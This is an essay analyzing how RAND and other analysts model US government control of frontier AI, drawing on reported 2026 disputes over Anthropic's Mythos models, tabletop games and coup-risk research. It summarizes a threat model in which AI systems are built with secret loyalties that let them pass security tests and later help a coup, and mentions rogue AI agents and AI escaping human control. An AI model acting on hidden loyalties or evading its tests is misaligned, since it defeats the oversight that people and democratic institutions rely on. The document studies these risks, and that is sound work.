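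The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's study of nationalization wouldn't authorize a president to seize anything. Congress would have to pass another law and find the money. The bill's immediate effect would come from its rules on deployment. Developers would have to give the Energy Department detailed information about how they designed and trained their models, and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day for deploying a system without complying. A company that ignored the rule for a year would owe at least $365 million, or about 0.04 percent of OpenAI's March valuation.

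## What the scenarios assume about the state

RAND's scenario The New '90s depends on a decision by "the government" to take direct control of AI development. Any scenario in which the state takes control this way assumes that the state acts as a single body, that it is able to run AI development, that its control is legitimate, and that nobody else holds a veto.

### A divided government

In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that by April the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was using Mythos Preview, the company's most powerful model. Two sources said the agency had access to the model, and one said others in the Defense Department were using it too. At the time, the department was arguing in court that Anthropic's tools threatened national security.

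Reuters' *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) relayed the story but couldn't immediately verify it. Two reports in June supported it. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter, who said that parts of the NSA had just lost access to a newer version, Mythos 5. The Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that an Anthropic model had found weaknesses in classified systems. These sources are anonymous, and the NSA declined to comment. But FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026) notes that when Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in August, she cited the government's use of Mythos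 as a reason to doubt that the administration's stated security concerns were sincere.

The NSA lost Mythos 5 because of an export restriction that a third part of the government, the Commerce Department, imposed in June. Anthropic complied by withdrawing its newest models from everyone, and some NSA analysts learned a week later that they would lose access. The NSA had been using a model whose release Commerce controlled, made by a company that the Pentagon had excluded as a supplier.

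The government continued to contradict itself through the summer. In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest military contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by September 1, or risk all their Pentagon business. Within a month the contractors heard that they could ignore the order for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an article republished by ChinaTechNews. On September 1, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said "We trust Anthropic" in an interview reported in Axios' *Lutnick: Anthropic is "back on the right side" with Trump administration* (2026). Two days later the Pentagon's Emil Michael posted that the company was still a designated supply-chain risk. The procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman told FedScoop that the contradiction was real.

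The government's behavior could be more coherent than it looks. A department might consider a supplier too unreliable for weapons but still use the supplier's model to find security holes in its own networks. The Air Force letter is consistent with this reading, since it covered weapons and control systems. The government's legal argument is harder to reconcile with it, because its lawyers warned that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged model. An agency that believed this would be unlikely to try the company's model on classified networks.

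Officials were also competing to make the policy. Commerce has most of the legal powers over AI, including export controls and model testing, while the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy has few. Curi reported in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026) that the two were competing for influence at a G20 meeting in September. A White House spokesperson called this "fake news". A month later, Curi reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) that President Trump's new AI task force had to reconcile "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had encouraged some oversight of new models, while Michael and the outside adviser David Sacks worried that it would slow development. Scott Kupor, who co-chairs the task force, said there was "no daylight" between the president and anyone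 else on the need to win.

Both descriptions can be true, because people who agree on winning may disagree about whether to restrict Anthropic. Someone with the president's authority then has to settle the dispute. Wiles did much of this work for eight months, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*, and her departure as chief of staff was one of the upheavals that left that void. Trump's own view also changed quickly. In June he told Axios that he had come to see Anthropic as a national-security threat the week before, but suggested that relations had since improved.

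RAND's Day After exercises allow for some disagreement, since each participant represents a department. But a session ends once the committee has recommended a course to the president, so participants never find out whether one department's order has disabled another's tools. An emergency might lead the agencies to act together, as wars sometimes do, but only if officials agreed about the danger, which they did not in 2026.

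### Expertise and capacity

Participants in RAND's exercises doubted that the government could manage an AI crisis. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the Robot Insurgency runs wanted a way to assess an AI model quickly, work out who had launched it and develop countermeasures. Officials would need the owners of the affected networks, as well as the companies' experts, to tell them what the software was doing. Participants rated the government's ability to shut down infected robots and infrastructure as poor, and said nobody had done the planning.

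A slow assessment of who was responsible could be very damaging in that scenario. If China had launched the attack, participants would have treated it as an act of war and prepared for Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI agent had launched it, they would have wanted China's help to lock down networks before the agent spread. The government couldn't do both. Even if it owned every AI company in the country, the president could still choose the wrong response because the analysis arrived a week late.

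These opinions deserve some weight, but most didn't come from officials. According to the published breakdown, 17 of the 50 participants were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 took part in the same run. The other 33 participants were analysts at RAND and elsewhere. The designers also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants' failure to identify the attacker isn't evidence of how well real investigators would do.

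The government's AI testing center, formerly CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, provides firmer evidence. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April, the next one resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute has been filling in. The center has also stopped publishing its research. The Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth up to $100 million a year, ten times the center's budget.

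In April, CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, had no access to Mythos, although the NSA did, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The administration had spent the previous year reducing CISA's capacity, but Axios could not establish whether turmoil at the agency had delayed its access.

The NSA is the best counterexample. Senator Mark Warner, citing the agency's director, said that Mythos had gotten into nearly all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later said that Warner had misunderstood a controlled test of internal networks. Even by the official's account, the agency had people who could put a frontier model to serious use within weeks of getting it. It also reportedly had help from about half a dozen Anthropic engineers working inside the agency, according to Ferreira (2026), in *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive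 cyber operations,' report claims*.

So the state did have the ability, but it depended on a company's model and staff, and part of it disappeared when Commerce intervened. A takeover might secure the model, but keeping the staff would be harder, partly because of the working conditions in secure facilities. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes windowless rooms, bans on personal devices, intrusive vetting and limits on foreign travel. He expects such conditions to hurt recruitment and slow research, though he also thinks companies will eventually need the government's help to keep out foreign spies.

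### The danger of a coup

Belfield defines a legitimate AI project as one that people widely accept as fair and spreads the benefits broadly. He adds that the resulting changes may be profound enough to require democratic consent. An elected government can claim that consent more easily than a company can. But a few officials could use a centralized project to free themselves from the elections, courts and legislatures that made their authority legitimate.

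Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. So far, anyone seizing power has needed many soldiers to obey and many officials to keep the state running, and the attempt could fail if enough of them refused. If AI systems could do that work, a very small group, or even one person, might succeed in an established democracy.

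Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen:

- Political or military leaders replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project builds in secret loyalties, so that military robots, for example, pass their security tests and later carry out a coup.
- A few senior people keep for themselves AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design, and use it to gain power until they can take over.

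A government-run project would make the first and last of these easier. It would put the best model under the same command as the army, and its secrecy would limit how many people knew what the model could do. Barnett and Scher list "authoritarian power grabs" among the failures that a US national project would have to avoid.

The reply is that concentrated private control is just as dangerous, a fear that also underlies Aschenbrenner's case for a government project. Davidson and colleagues share this fear, since an executive could plant secret loyalties in systems sold to the armed forces. They therefore argue against concentrated control in general, and their argument favors companies over the state only if there are several companies.

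An executive trying to seize power would have to subvert or defeat the army, which a president already commands. But a president also faces Congress, judges and voters, while a company's founder may face only a friendly board. Whether public control is safer depends on whether those checks still work inside a secret program. They hardly worked during the Manhattan Project, when most members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for.

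Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to adopt and enforce rules against this kind of misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent supplier. A merged national project would rule out buying from multiple suppliers unless it left some competitors in business.

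Oversight has recently become less independent. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story carried by ABC News, that White House officials had asked the AI testing center to report to them informally. Critics fear the center will soften its findings to please the industry or the president. Others think being closer to the president could bring it prominence and money. Both could happen, but even a better-funded center would do little to check the White House if it published nothing.

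Rules built into models could also conflict with the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses". A coup is unlawful, so a model could refuse to help with one and still meet that demand. The conflict would arise when a commander gives an order of disputed legality and the model has to decide whether to follow it. Pentagon officials regarded Anthropic's ability to train its objections into Claude as a security risk, but someone worried about coups would see that ability as part of the protection against them.

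### Three kinds of project

Belfield compares three ways to build advanced AI: private projects by large technology companies, a national project, and a partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and companies. He ranks them from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on seven criteria.

| Criterion | US-led allied | National | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as legitimate | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Secure against theft | 2 | 1 | 3 |
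| Safe | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Avoids harmful racing | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Peaceful | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Resists misuse | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Feasible | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Adding up the ranks gives the private and national projects 16 points each and the allied project 10. This sum treats every criterion as equally important, which few people would accept, but it shows that the table offers little support for a simple case for nationalization. A national project does better on legitimacy, security and safety. It does worse on misuse because it concentrates power that somebody could turn against democracy, and worse on peace because other states may fear an attack and respond with threats or a race of their own.

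Belfield models the allied project on the F-35 fighter program, in which allies share the cost and receive limited access. He expects Washington to make the final decisions while allies and companies give advice and can withdraw. The partners would have to tell one another when a training run was starting and what it would involve, so a small group would find it harder to act in secret. Allies also have resources the United States needs, such as Dutch chipmaking equipment and Taiwanese chip factories.

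But the allies' leverage would shrink over time, because Belfield would put the computers in the United States, under American security. An ally that withdrew could stop future deliveries but couldn't recover the chips already installed. Belfield himself also doubts that East Asian governments would defy the country that defends them. The top rank for resisting misuse therefore depends on allies noticing a problem early and being willing to act.

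The last row may be the most important. Private projects already exist, while an allied one would need several governments to agree on money, access and control. The US government showed little interest in that kind of sharing in June 2026, when its restriction on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shut out British and Japanese citizens as well as Chinese ones. Belfield also thinks a fully state-run project is very unlikely, because of its cost, the legal obstacles and the government's lack of recent experience running anything similar.

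### Who could stop the government

Courts came closest to a veto in 2026. Judge Lin suspended most of the measures against Anthropic within a month, and the government's own use of Mythos later counted against it. A divided state is easier to defeat in court because one agency's conduct becomes evidence against another's claims. But the D.C. Circuit upheld a second designation, so the outcome depended on which law officials had used.

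Cloud providers can obstruct a project that runs on their machines. In the known example from 2026, however, Amazon's cloud division reportedly helped bring about a government restriction by alerting officials to the problem with Fable 5. The Cairo Review suggests that such companies could become "quasi-regulators" of AI. They would find it harder to resist Washington than to influence it, because the Defense Production Act is well suited to orders for computing time.

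Investors can make a takeover expensive, though they can't forbid it. OpenAI's March 2026 funding round set a high starting point for any compensation. Belfield points out that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that much of this reflects hopes for AI. If a seizure destroyed those hopes, shareholders in chipmakers and cloud companies would lose money too. The government would owe most of them nothing, but many of them vote and some finance political campaigns.

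Employees have a weaker legal position but possibly more practical power. Staff protests save OpenBrain's chief executive in "AI 2027", but The Cairo Review argues that real officials would be less accommodating and would respond to an employee revolt against defense work with procurement, export controls or the Defense Production Act. None of those can make an engineer think hard about a problem. The Anthropic engineers reported to be inside the NSA in June 2026 were there to help, so nobody had used this leverage. If they had resigned or the company had recalled them, the agency would have had to run its most sensitive tests without the people who knew the model best.

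## How far the analysts' position explains their assumptions

Every participant in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise plays a government official. Nobody represents the courts, cloud providers, investors or employees, who can all obstruct a government that wants control of an AI company. One possible explanation is the analysts' institutional position (their employers, clients, careers and audience).

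The hypothesis is that analysts who work for or with defense institutions, or write to influence them, tend to treat the state as the decision-maker and the company as the object of its decisions. An analyst can do this without favoring nationalization, because a state that chooses to leave companies alone is still making the decision. Since the hypothesis describes a tendency, testing it requires a comparison with analysts in other positions. The assumption that the state will take charge could also be correct, even if an analyst holds it purely out of habit.

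An institution could influence a scenario through the client who pays for it, the people who take part, or the wording of the question. If the client causes the tendency, it should weaken when the money comes from elsewhere. If the participants cause it, company staff should reach different conclusions from officials. If the wording causes it, the same people should give different answers when the question is reworded.

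### Who pays for the work

RAND began in 1946 as Project RAND, a research contract between the Army Air Forces and the Douglas Aircraft Company. It became an independent nonprofit two years later, partly because a military planning group inside one manufacturer had a conflict of interest. This history does little to explain scenarios of government takeover, though it might explain a habit of writing for generals. Douglas was a private company that sold aircraft to the military, and an analyst who regarded that arrangement as normal would expect the government to get its AI through contracts.

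RAND is still connected to the Pentagon. When the 2025 scenario set appeared, Barry Pavel, the lead author of both sets, was directing RAND's National Security Research Division and a federally funded defense research center within it. He had worked on national security for more than three decades. However, no defense agency commissioned the 2025 set. Gifts from RAND's supporters and income from RAND's operations funded it.

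The Robot Insurgency exercises had the same kinds of funding. Smith and colleagues name donors including Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. RAND says its donors have no influence over findings or recommendations. Donors can still affect which questions analysts study, and several of these donors support work on catastrophic risks from AI. That could help explain why RAND wrote a scenario about rogue AI agents, but not why only officials have roles in it.

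An older RAND project fits poorly with the idea that clients determine who takes part in the exercises. In the 1990s, RAND used its Day After method to study attacks on computer networks for the Pentagon. The exercises behind RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* included representatives of telecommunications and information-systems companies as well as senior national-security officials. By contrast, Robot Insurgency, which RAND started on its own initiative, lists no industry participants. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but they go against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which defense funding keeps companies out of the exercises.

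An employer can influence analysts' assumptions even when no client is paying for the work. RAND's analysts want officials to read their work, and some of the analysts will apply for government jobs. Nobody has measured the effect of either incentive on these scenarios.

### Who takes part

Smith and colleagues classify the participants in the four Robot Insurgency runs as follows, with totals added here:

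| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts, from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All participants | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

The table has no row for companies, so it doesn't show whether any of the former officials or outside analysts had worked for one. RAND invited serving officials from the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, and the State, Treasury and Commerce departments, and looked for outside analysts in universities and think tanks.

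Nobody was assigned to speak for a company either. A participant playing a cabinet secretary could argue on industry's behalf, but only as a member of the government. This matters because participants repeatedly wanted information and help that companies could provide. They wanted to know who owned the rogue agents and whether the attack was an accident. To shut down infected robots, they expected to need help from the firms that built, sold and operated them, including foreign firms. In two runs, they also discussed whether shutdown switches would threaten civil rights and whether the government could work with so many manufacturers.

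No company took part in the exercise, so none could refuse to cooperate. A robot maker might have said that a remote switch would give hackers a new target, or that it would cooperate only if the government covered its legal liability. Some participants foresaw such objections, but they didn't have to bargain with a company that raised them. The exercise therefore makes cooperation look more like a procedure that hasn't been set up yet than a negotiation that might fail.

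The table allows a rough test of whether working for the government explains participants' assumptions. Everyone in run 4 was a current or former official, compared with one of the 12 participants in run 3. But Smith and colleagues report that participants in all four runs wanted to shut down infected systems and doubted that the government could do it. The paper mentions no difference between officials and analysts. This suggests that participants' assigned roles influenced them more than their actual jobs.

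The test is weak, though, because Smith and colleagues weren't looking for such a difference, adjusted the scenario slightly between runs, and combined the results. Many of the analysts also belong to the same professional world as the officials, so a group of software engineers playing cabinet secretaries would be a better comparison.

The only roles available were in government, which focused the discussion on what the government should do, but participants didn't demand a takeover of the AI companies. They disagreed about whether the government should build its own capability to analyze AI models or arrange fast access to the companies' experts.

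Participants in RAND's exercises about an AI-designed virus came from similar groups. Shenk and colleagues describe them as senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. Some of the experts might have come from companies. One of the main issues was whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Participants also weighed security against scientific and commercial progress. A developer would care about both questions, but RAND put them to people advising the government.

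Robot Insurgency had no participants from companies, but this isn't true of the whole series. RAND's later report on economic and social effects, published in November 2026, drew on people from business and civil society as well as government.

### How the question is put

The script for RAND's 2025 interviews is better evidence of a tilt toward the state. Its two questions about control covered private leadership and a government takeover, but no arrangement in between.

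The two questions also treat the government's competence differently. In the question about private leadership, the government "largely struggles to understand or influence" AI. The question about a takeover compares it to "taking control over the development of nuclear technologies" and doesn't suggest that officials might struggle to run what they had taken. A fairer pair of questions would have asked about private companies supervised by a government that understands them, and a takeover by one that doesn't. Pavel and several of the same colleagues had concluded in 2023 that the government understood AI less well than the leading developers did, so they may have seen the first question as a description of the present. But a government that doesn't understand AI would have the same weakness after a takeover.

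The early scenarios that interviewees discussed had a similar slant. RAND sorted them under the headings "Governance Wins" and "Governance Loses". In "Anarchy", one of the losing scenarios, non-state actors harness AGI while states weaken and societies fragment. Companies are non-state actors too, yet none of the early scenarios describes a company that has AGI and uses it well. In The Wild Frontier, one of the final scenarios, Pavel and colleagues still group corporations with criminals and political radicals as possible sources of disruption.

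In another losing scenario, however, a single country or alliance dominates AGI and everyone else is left out. The team didn't assume that more state power was always better, even when the state might be the United States.

RAND also measures success in its final eight scenarios by the power of states. If a company developed AGI, sold it cheaply worldwide, helped cure several diseases and became more influential than most governments, the outcome would probably count as weakening both the United States and its adversaries. RAND puts scenarios in which AI systems escape human control in the same category, though a health ministry would judge the two outcomes very differently.

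Pavel and colleagues report that the experts they interviewed were generally reluctant to treat the outcome as the United States simply winning or losing, so the team added more complicated results. Several interviewees also proposed public-private partnerships, which the script hadn't mentioned. The script's wording made some answers easier to give without preventing others. Nobody asked a comparable group the same questions in neutral terms, so the size of the wording's effect is unknown.

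Other defense-oriented work starts from the same concern with national power. Pavel and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nations could rise or fall depending on how they "harness and manage" AI. CNAS asks how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. These are reasonable questions, but in both, a company matters mainly as a resource that a country uses well or badly.

### A game with seats for companies

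Researchers at Oxford and Cambridge developed Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which two teams play the American and Chinese governments and two play technology companies such as Microsoft or Tencent. Each team has its own conditions for winning and can keep its research or other actions secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what three facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

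The groups of players came from universities, AI companies, think tanks and insurers, among others, and most players weren't defense officials. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI. If analysts focus on the state because of where they work, this game should give companies more power.

In the games Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, teams playing American companies frequently deceived their government, and did so more often than teams playing Chinese companies. They often wanted favorable regulation in return for cooperation. Some refused to develop autonomous weapons, while others agreed in exchange for resources. When the US government formed a partnership with a company, the company often kept the final decision on deploying the most advanced AI, while the government offered military protection. The team playing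 the US government very rarely used the Defense Production Act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think the companies had by then become too rich and influential for such a drastic step.

Part of this result comes from the rules. When the American team tried to nationalize a company, the facilitator could require the team to pass an extra test, representing opposition in Congress or a court challenge. Those obstacles are realistic, but because the designers wrote them into the rules, the game can't provide independent evidence that nationalization is hard.

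Governments still played a large part in AI development in many games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that the two states competed directly in "a large minority" of them. This often required efforts to nationalize companies, and they count public-private partnerships as nationalization. Chinese government and company players tended to sit together and act as one team without being told to. American companies usually sided with the US government too, but less reliably.

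The facilitators also concluded that nationalization, especially with an international agreement, was the most effective way to make competing developers cooperate. The companies' behavior in the games supported this view. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team ever took it. Their conclusion is a problem for the hypothesis, because these researchers weren't working for a defense institution and had given companies a full part in the game.

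Many players also rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect this was partly a failure of imagination, and point to the East India Company's dominance in the 1700s. The assumption that governments will remain more powerful than companies seems common well beyond the Pentagon.

The facilitators noticed that players' backgrounds mattered. People with technical training concentrated on research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets. This is the most direct support for the idea that participants' careers influence a scenario, but it rests on the facilitators' impressions rather than measurement. The three facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and give no exact count of nationalizations.

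Their own position may also have influenced the game's makers. They made the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and people with that aim may be quick to notice reckless companies. Comparing their work with RAND's therefore means comparing two groups that may both be biased.

### The Canadian workshop

Canada is a useful comparison because its government takes part in national-security planning but has little control over the leading AI companies, most of which are American. The Ottawa workshop also included AI industry representatives. If analysts give government the deciding role because their own government could play it, Canadian scenarios should do so less often.

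Cass-Beggs and da Mota do give companies far more power. In one version of their scenario about competing superintelligences, meaning AI far more capable than people, five private companies each control one. Two of the companies are American, two are Chinese and one is from another country. Either governments leave the companies alone, or the companies have gained control of governments and their armies. A small group around each chief executive makes the decisions, and some of these leaders are aggressive or hold extreme views.

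A second version has only two superintelligences, one controlled by the American government and the other by the Chinese. Each government has merged its country's competing AI companies into a national project, which the executive runs through the military. For a world with one superintelligence, Cass-Beggs and da Mota list American, Chinese and other owners, with separate versions for government and company control. They also include joint control by several governments through an international organization.

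They doubt that companies and governments would remain distinct in such a world. A company with a powerful enough AI could influence the government, and a government with one could take over more of the economy. Whoever controlled the first superintelligence would probably end up controlling both. None of RAND's eight scenarios includes a company that rules a state, which looks like good support for the hypothesis.

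However, an analyst can imagine companies making the decisions and still want the state to make them instead. For a world of competing superintelligences, Cass-Beggs and da Mota recommend bringing AI companies under democratic state control before the companies can build a superintelligence and take over the government. Because they take corporate power seriously, they recommend more state control than RAND does, and sooner.

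The analysts don't have much trust in a single state either. Ordinary checks and balances might fail if one faction controlled both the army and a superintelligence, so they suggest that even citizens of established democracies could be safer if the AI were under international control. Under that arrangement, rival military powers would share authority over the AI and could threaten anyone who tried to seize it.

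That proposal suits Canada, which would have no say over an American national project but might have some in an international one. It also suits Cass-Beggs and da Mota's employer, CIGI, which set up its AI program to advance international governance. More broadly, analysts may place control where their own institution has influence, which would fit RAND's focus on Washington and CIGI's on international bodies. But Cass-Beggs and da Mota also argue that a single government with unrivaled AI could become a tyranny, a reason that has nothing to do with Canada.

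### RAND's work on business and civil society

RAND itself has produced the clearest counterexample. In *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit*, Cibralic, Predd and Girven (2026) start from the premise that governments alone probably can't manage the risks of advanced AI in time. They interviewed people in business and civil society and drew on five RAND tabletop exercises to find out what those outside government could do.

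In this study, companies make many of the decisions. AI developers and cloud providers could set up separate risk departments, give staff a formal way to report problems to senior managers, and write safety cases, documented arguments that a system is safe enough. Smaller firms that only use AI could start by putting an executive in charge, listing their AI systems and making sure a person can overrule them in important cases. Large customers, investors and insurers could favor developers with good safety practices, and employers and unions could prepare for job losses. Cibralic and colleagues chose measures that existing law allows, so none has to wait for a government order.

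Predd also worked on the Robot Insurgency report, and Girven on the one about the AI-designed virus. They had the same employer when they wrote for a business audience, but gave companies a much larger part. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI also says its work is for decisionmakers in government and the private sector. Working at RAND evidently doesn't require analysts to treat companies as objects of policy.

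The study is less informative about the effect of who participated. It was designed to find out how organizations outside government could help, so it was almost bound to find that they could. It also changed the question, the audience and the people interviewed all at once. Its conclusion that private efforts can sometimes make up for gaps in government action still assumes that ideally the government would do the job.

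### Other explanations

The simplest alternative explanation is that analysts address the questions their readers face. A national security adviser needs to know what the president could order. RAND's analysts may know that companies make important decisions, but leave those decisions out because the reader can't make them. This explanation overlaps with the hypothesis, since the audience is part of the analysts' position, but it doesn't require the analysts to be biased. Readers may still mistake the simplification for a finding and expect companies to do as they are told.

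Some of RAND's vagueness about control may come from the AI field rather than from defense. Pavel and colleagues interviewed mainly AI experts for the 2025 set, and acknowledge that the scenarios may reflect those experts' interest in technical matters. The interviewees regularly raised the number of AGI developers as an important factor, and it became one of the two variables behind the scenarios. The Canadian set uses almost the same variable. This variable does little to show whether the developers are companies or governments.

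Former employees of the companies have also predicted state control. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked at OpenAI before he forecast a government project, and Daniel Kokotajlo worked there before he led the writing of "AI 2027". Neither learned his assumptions at a defense think tank, but both had become critics of OpenAI by the time they published, so they don't represent its management.

The hypothesis is easier to test if it applies only to people whom defense institutions employ, pay or invite. A defender of the hypothesis could argue that Aschenbrenner also counts as having a defense position because he was writing to influence Washington. But almost everyone who writes about AI and national security hopes that officials will read their work, so that standard would cover nearly every author and leave no comparison group.

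The US government intervened repeatedly in the AI industry during 2026, which is a further reason to expect state control. RAND published both of its scenario sets before these interventions, so they can't have caused its assumptions. But they suggest that the analysts were right to expect the government to be willing to intervene, in which case that expectation needs no special explanation.

The same events included developments that would be hard to produce in a game where nobody plays a company. Anthropic, for example, refused the Pentagon's terms and went to court. Participants who all played officials might have predicted the refusal, but none would have had a reason to refuse.

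### A comparison that could settle the matter

The existing works differ in too many ways to separate the effects of clients, participants and questions. Intelligence Rising and Robot Insurgency, for instance, have different players, rules, lengths and subjects. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have called for other teams to run games about AI futures and share their lessons, but identifying the cause of any difference would require a more controlled experiment.

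RAND could run its Two Moonshots scenario, in which a company claims to have AGI, with equal numbers of groups of national-security officials and groups of AI company employees. In half the groups of each kind, everyone would play the government, as in the standard exercise. In the other half, three participants would play the company and could reject the government's terms. Eight runs of each combination would make 32 runs and require about 400 people. That is a lot, but RAND had already completed 52 runs of its various scenarios by October 2025.

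Coders who didn't know the participants' employers would then record which powers each group wanted to give the state and whether the group would have used compulsion. If company employees playing cabinet secretaries wanted as much control as real officials did, the roles people played would explain their choices better than their jobs. If officials wanted much less control once somebody could refuse them, the empty seat in Robot Insurgency would be a serious flaw. If officials wanted more control than company employees in every version, the hypothesis about participants would have strong support.

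Each run would count as one result, because people in the same room influence one another. Suppose groups recommended compulsion in 12 of the 16 runs without company players and in 4 of the 16 with them. If the company players made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about once in 80 such experiments. A result of 9 against 7 would be very weak evidence of an effect, since chance would produce a gap at least that large more than 70 percent of the time.

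The effect of wording would be easier to test. A survey of a few hundred AI experts could give half of them RAND's original two questions and the other half a balanced pair, in which either the companies or the government might struggle. To test the effect of the audience, the organizers could tell some groups that their advice was going to the president and others that it was going to a company's board. They couldn't randomly assign analysts to different careers, so the influence of years spent at a defense institution would remain the hardest to measure.
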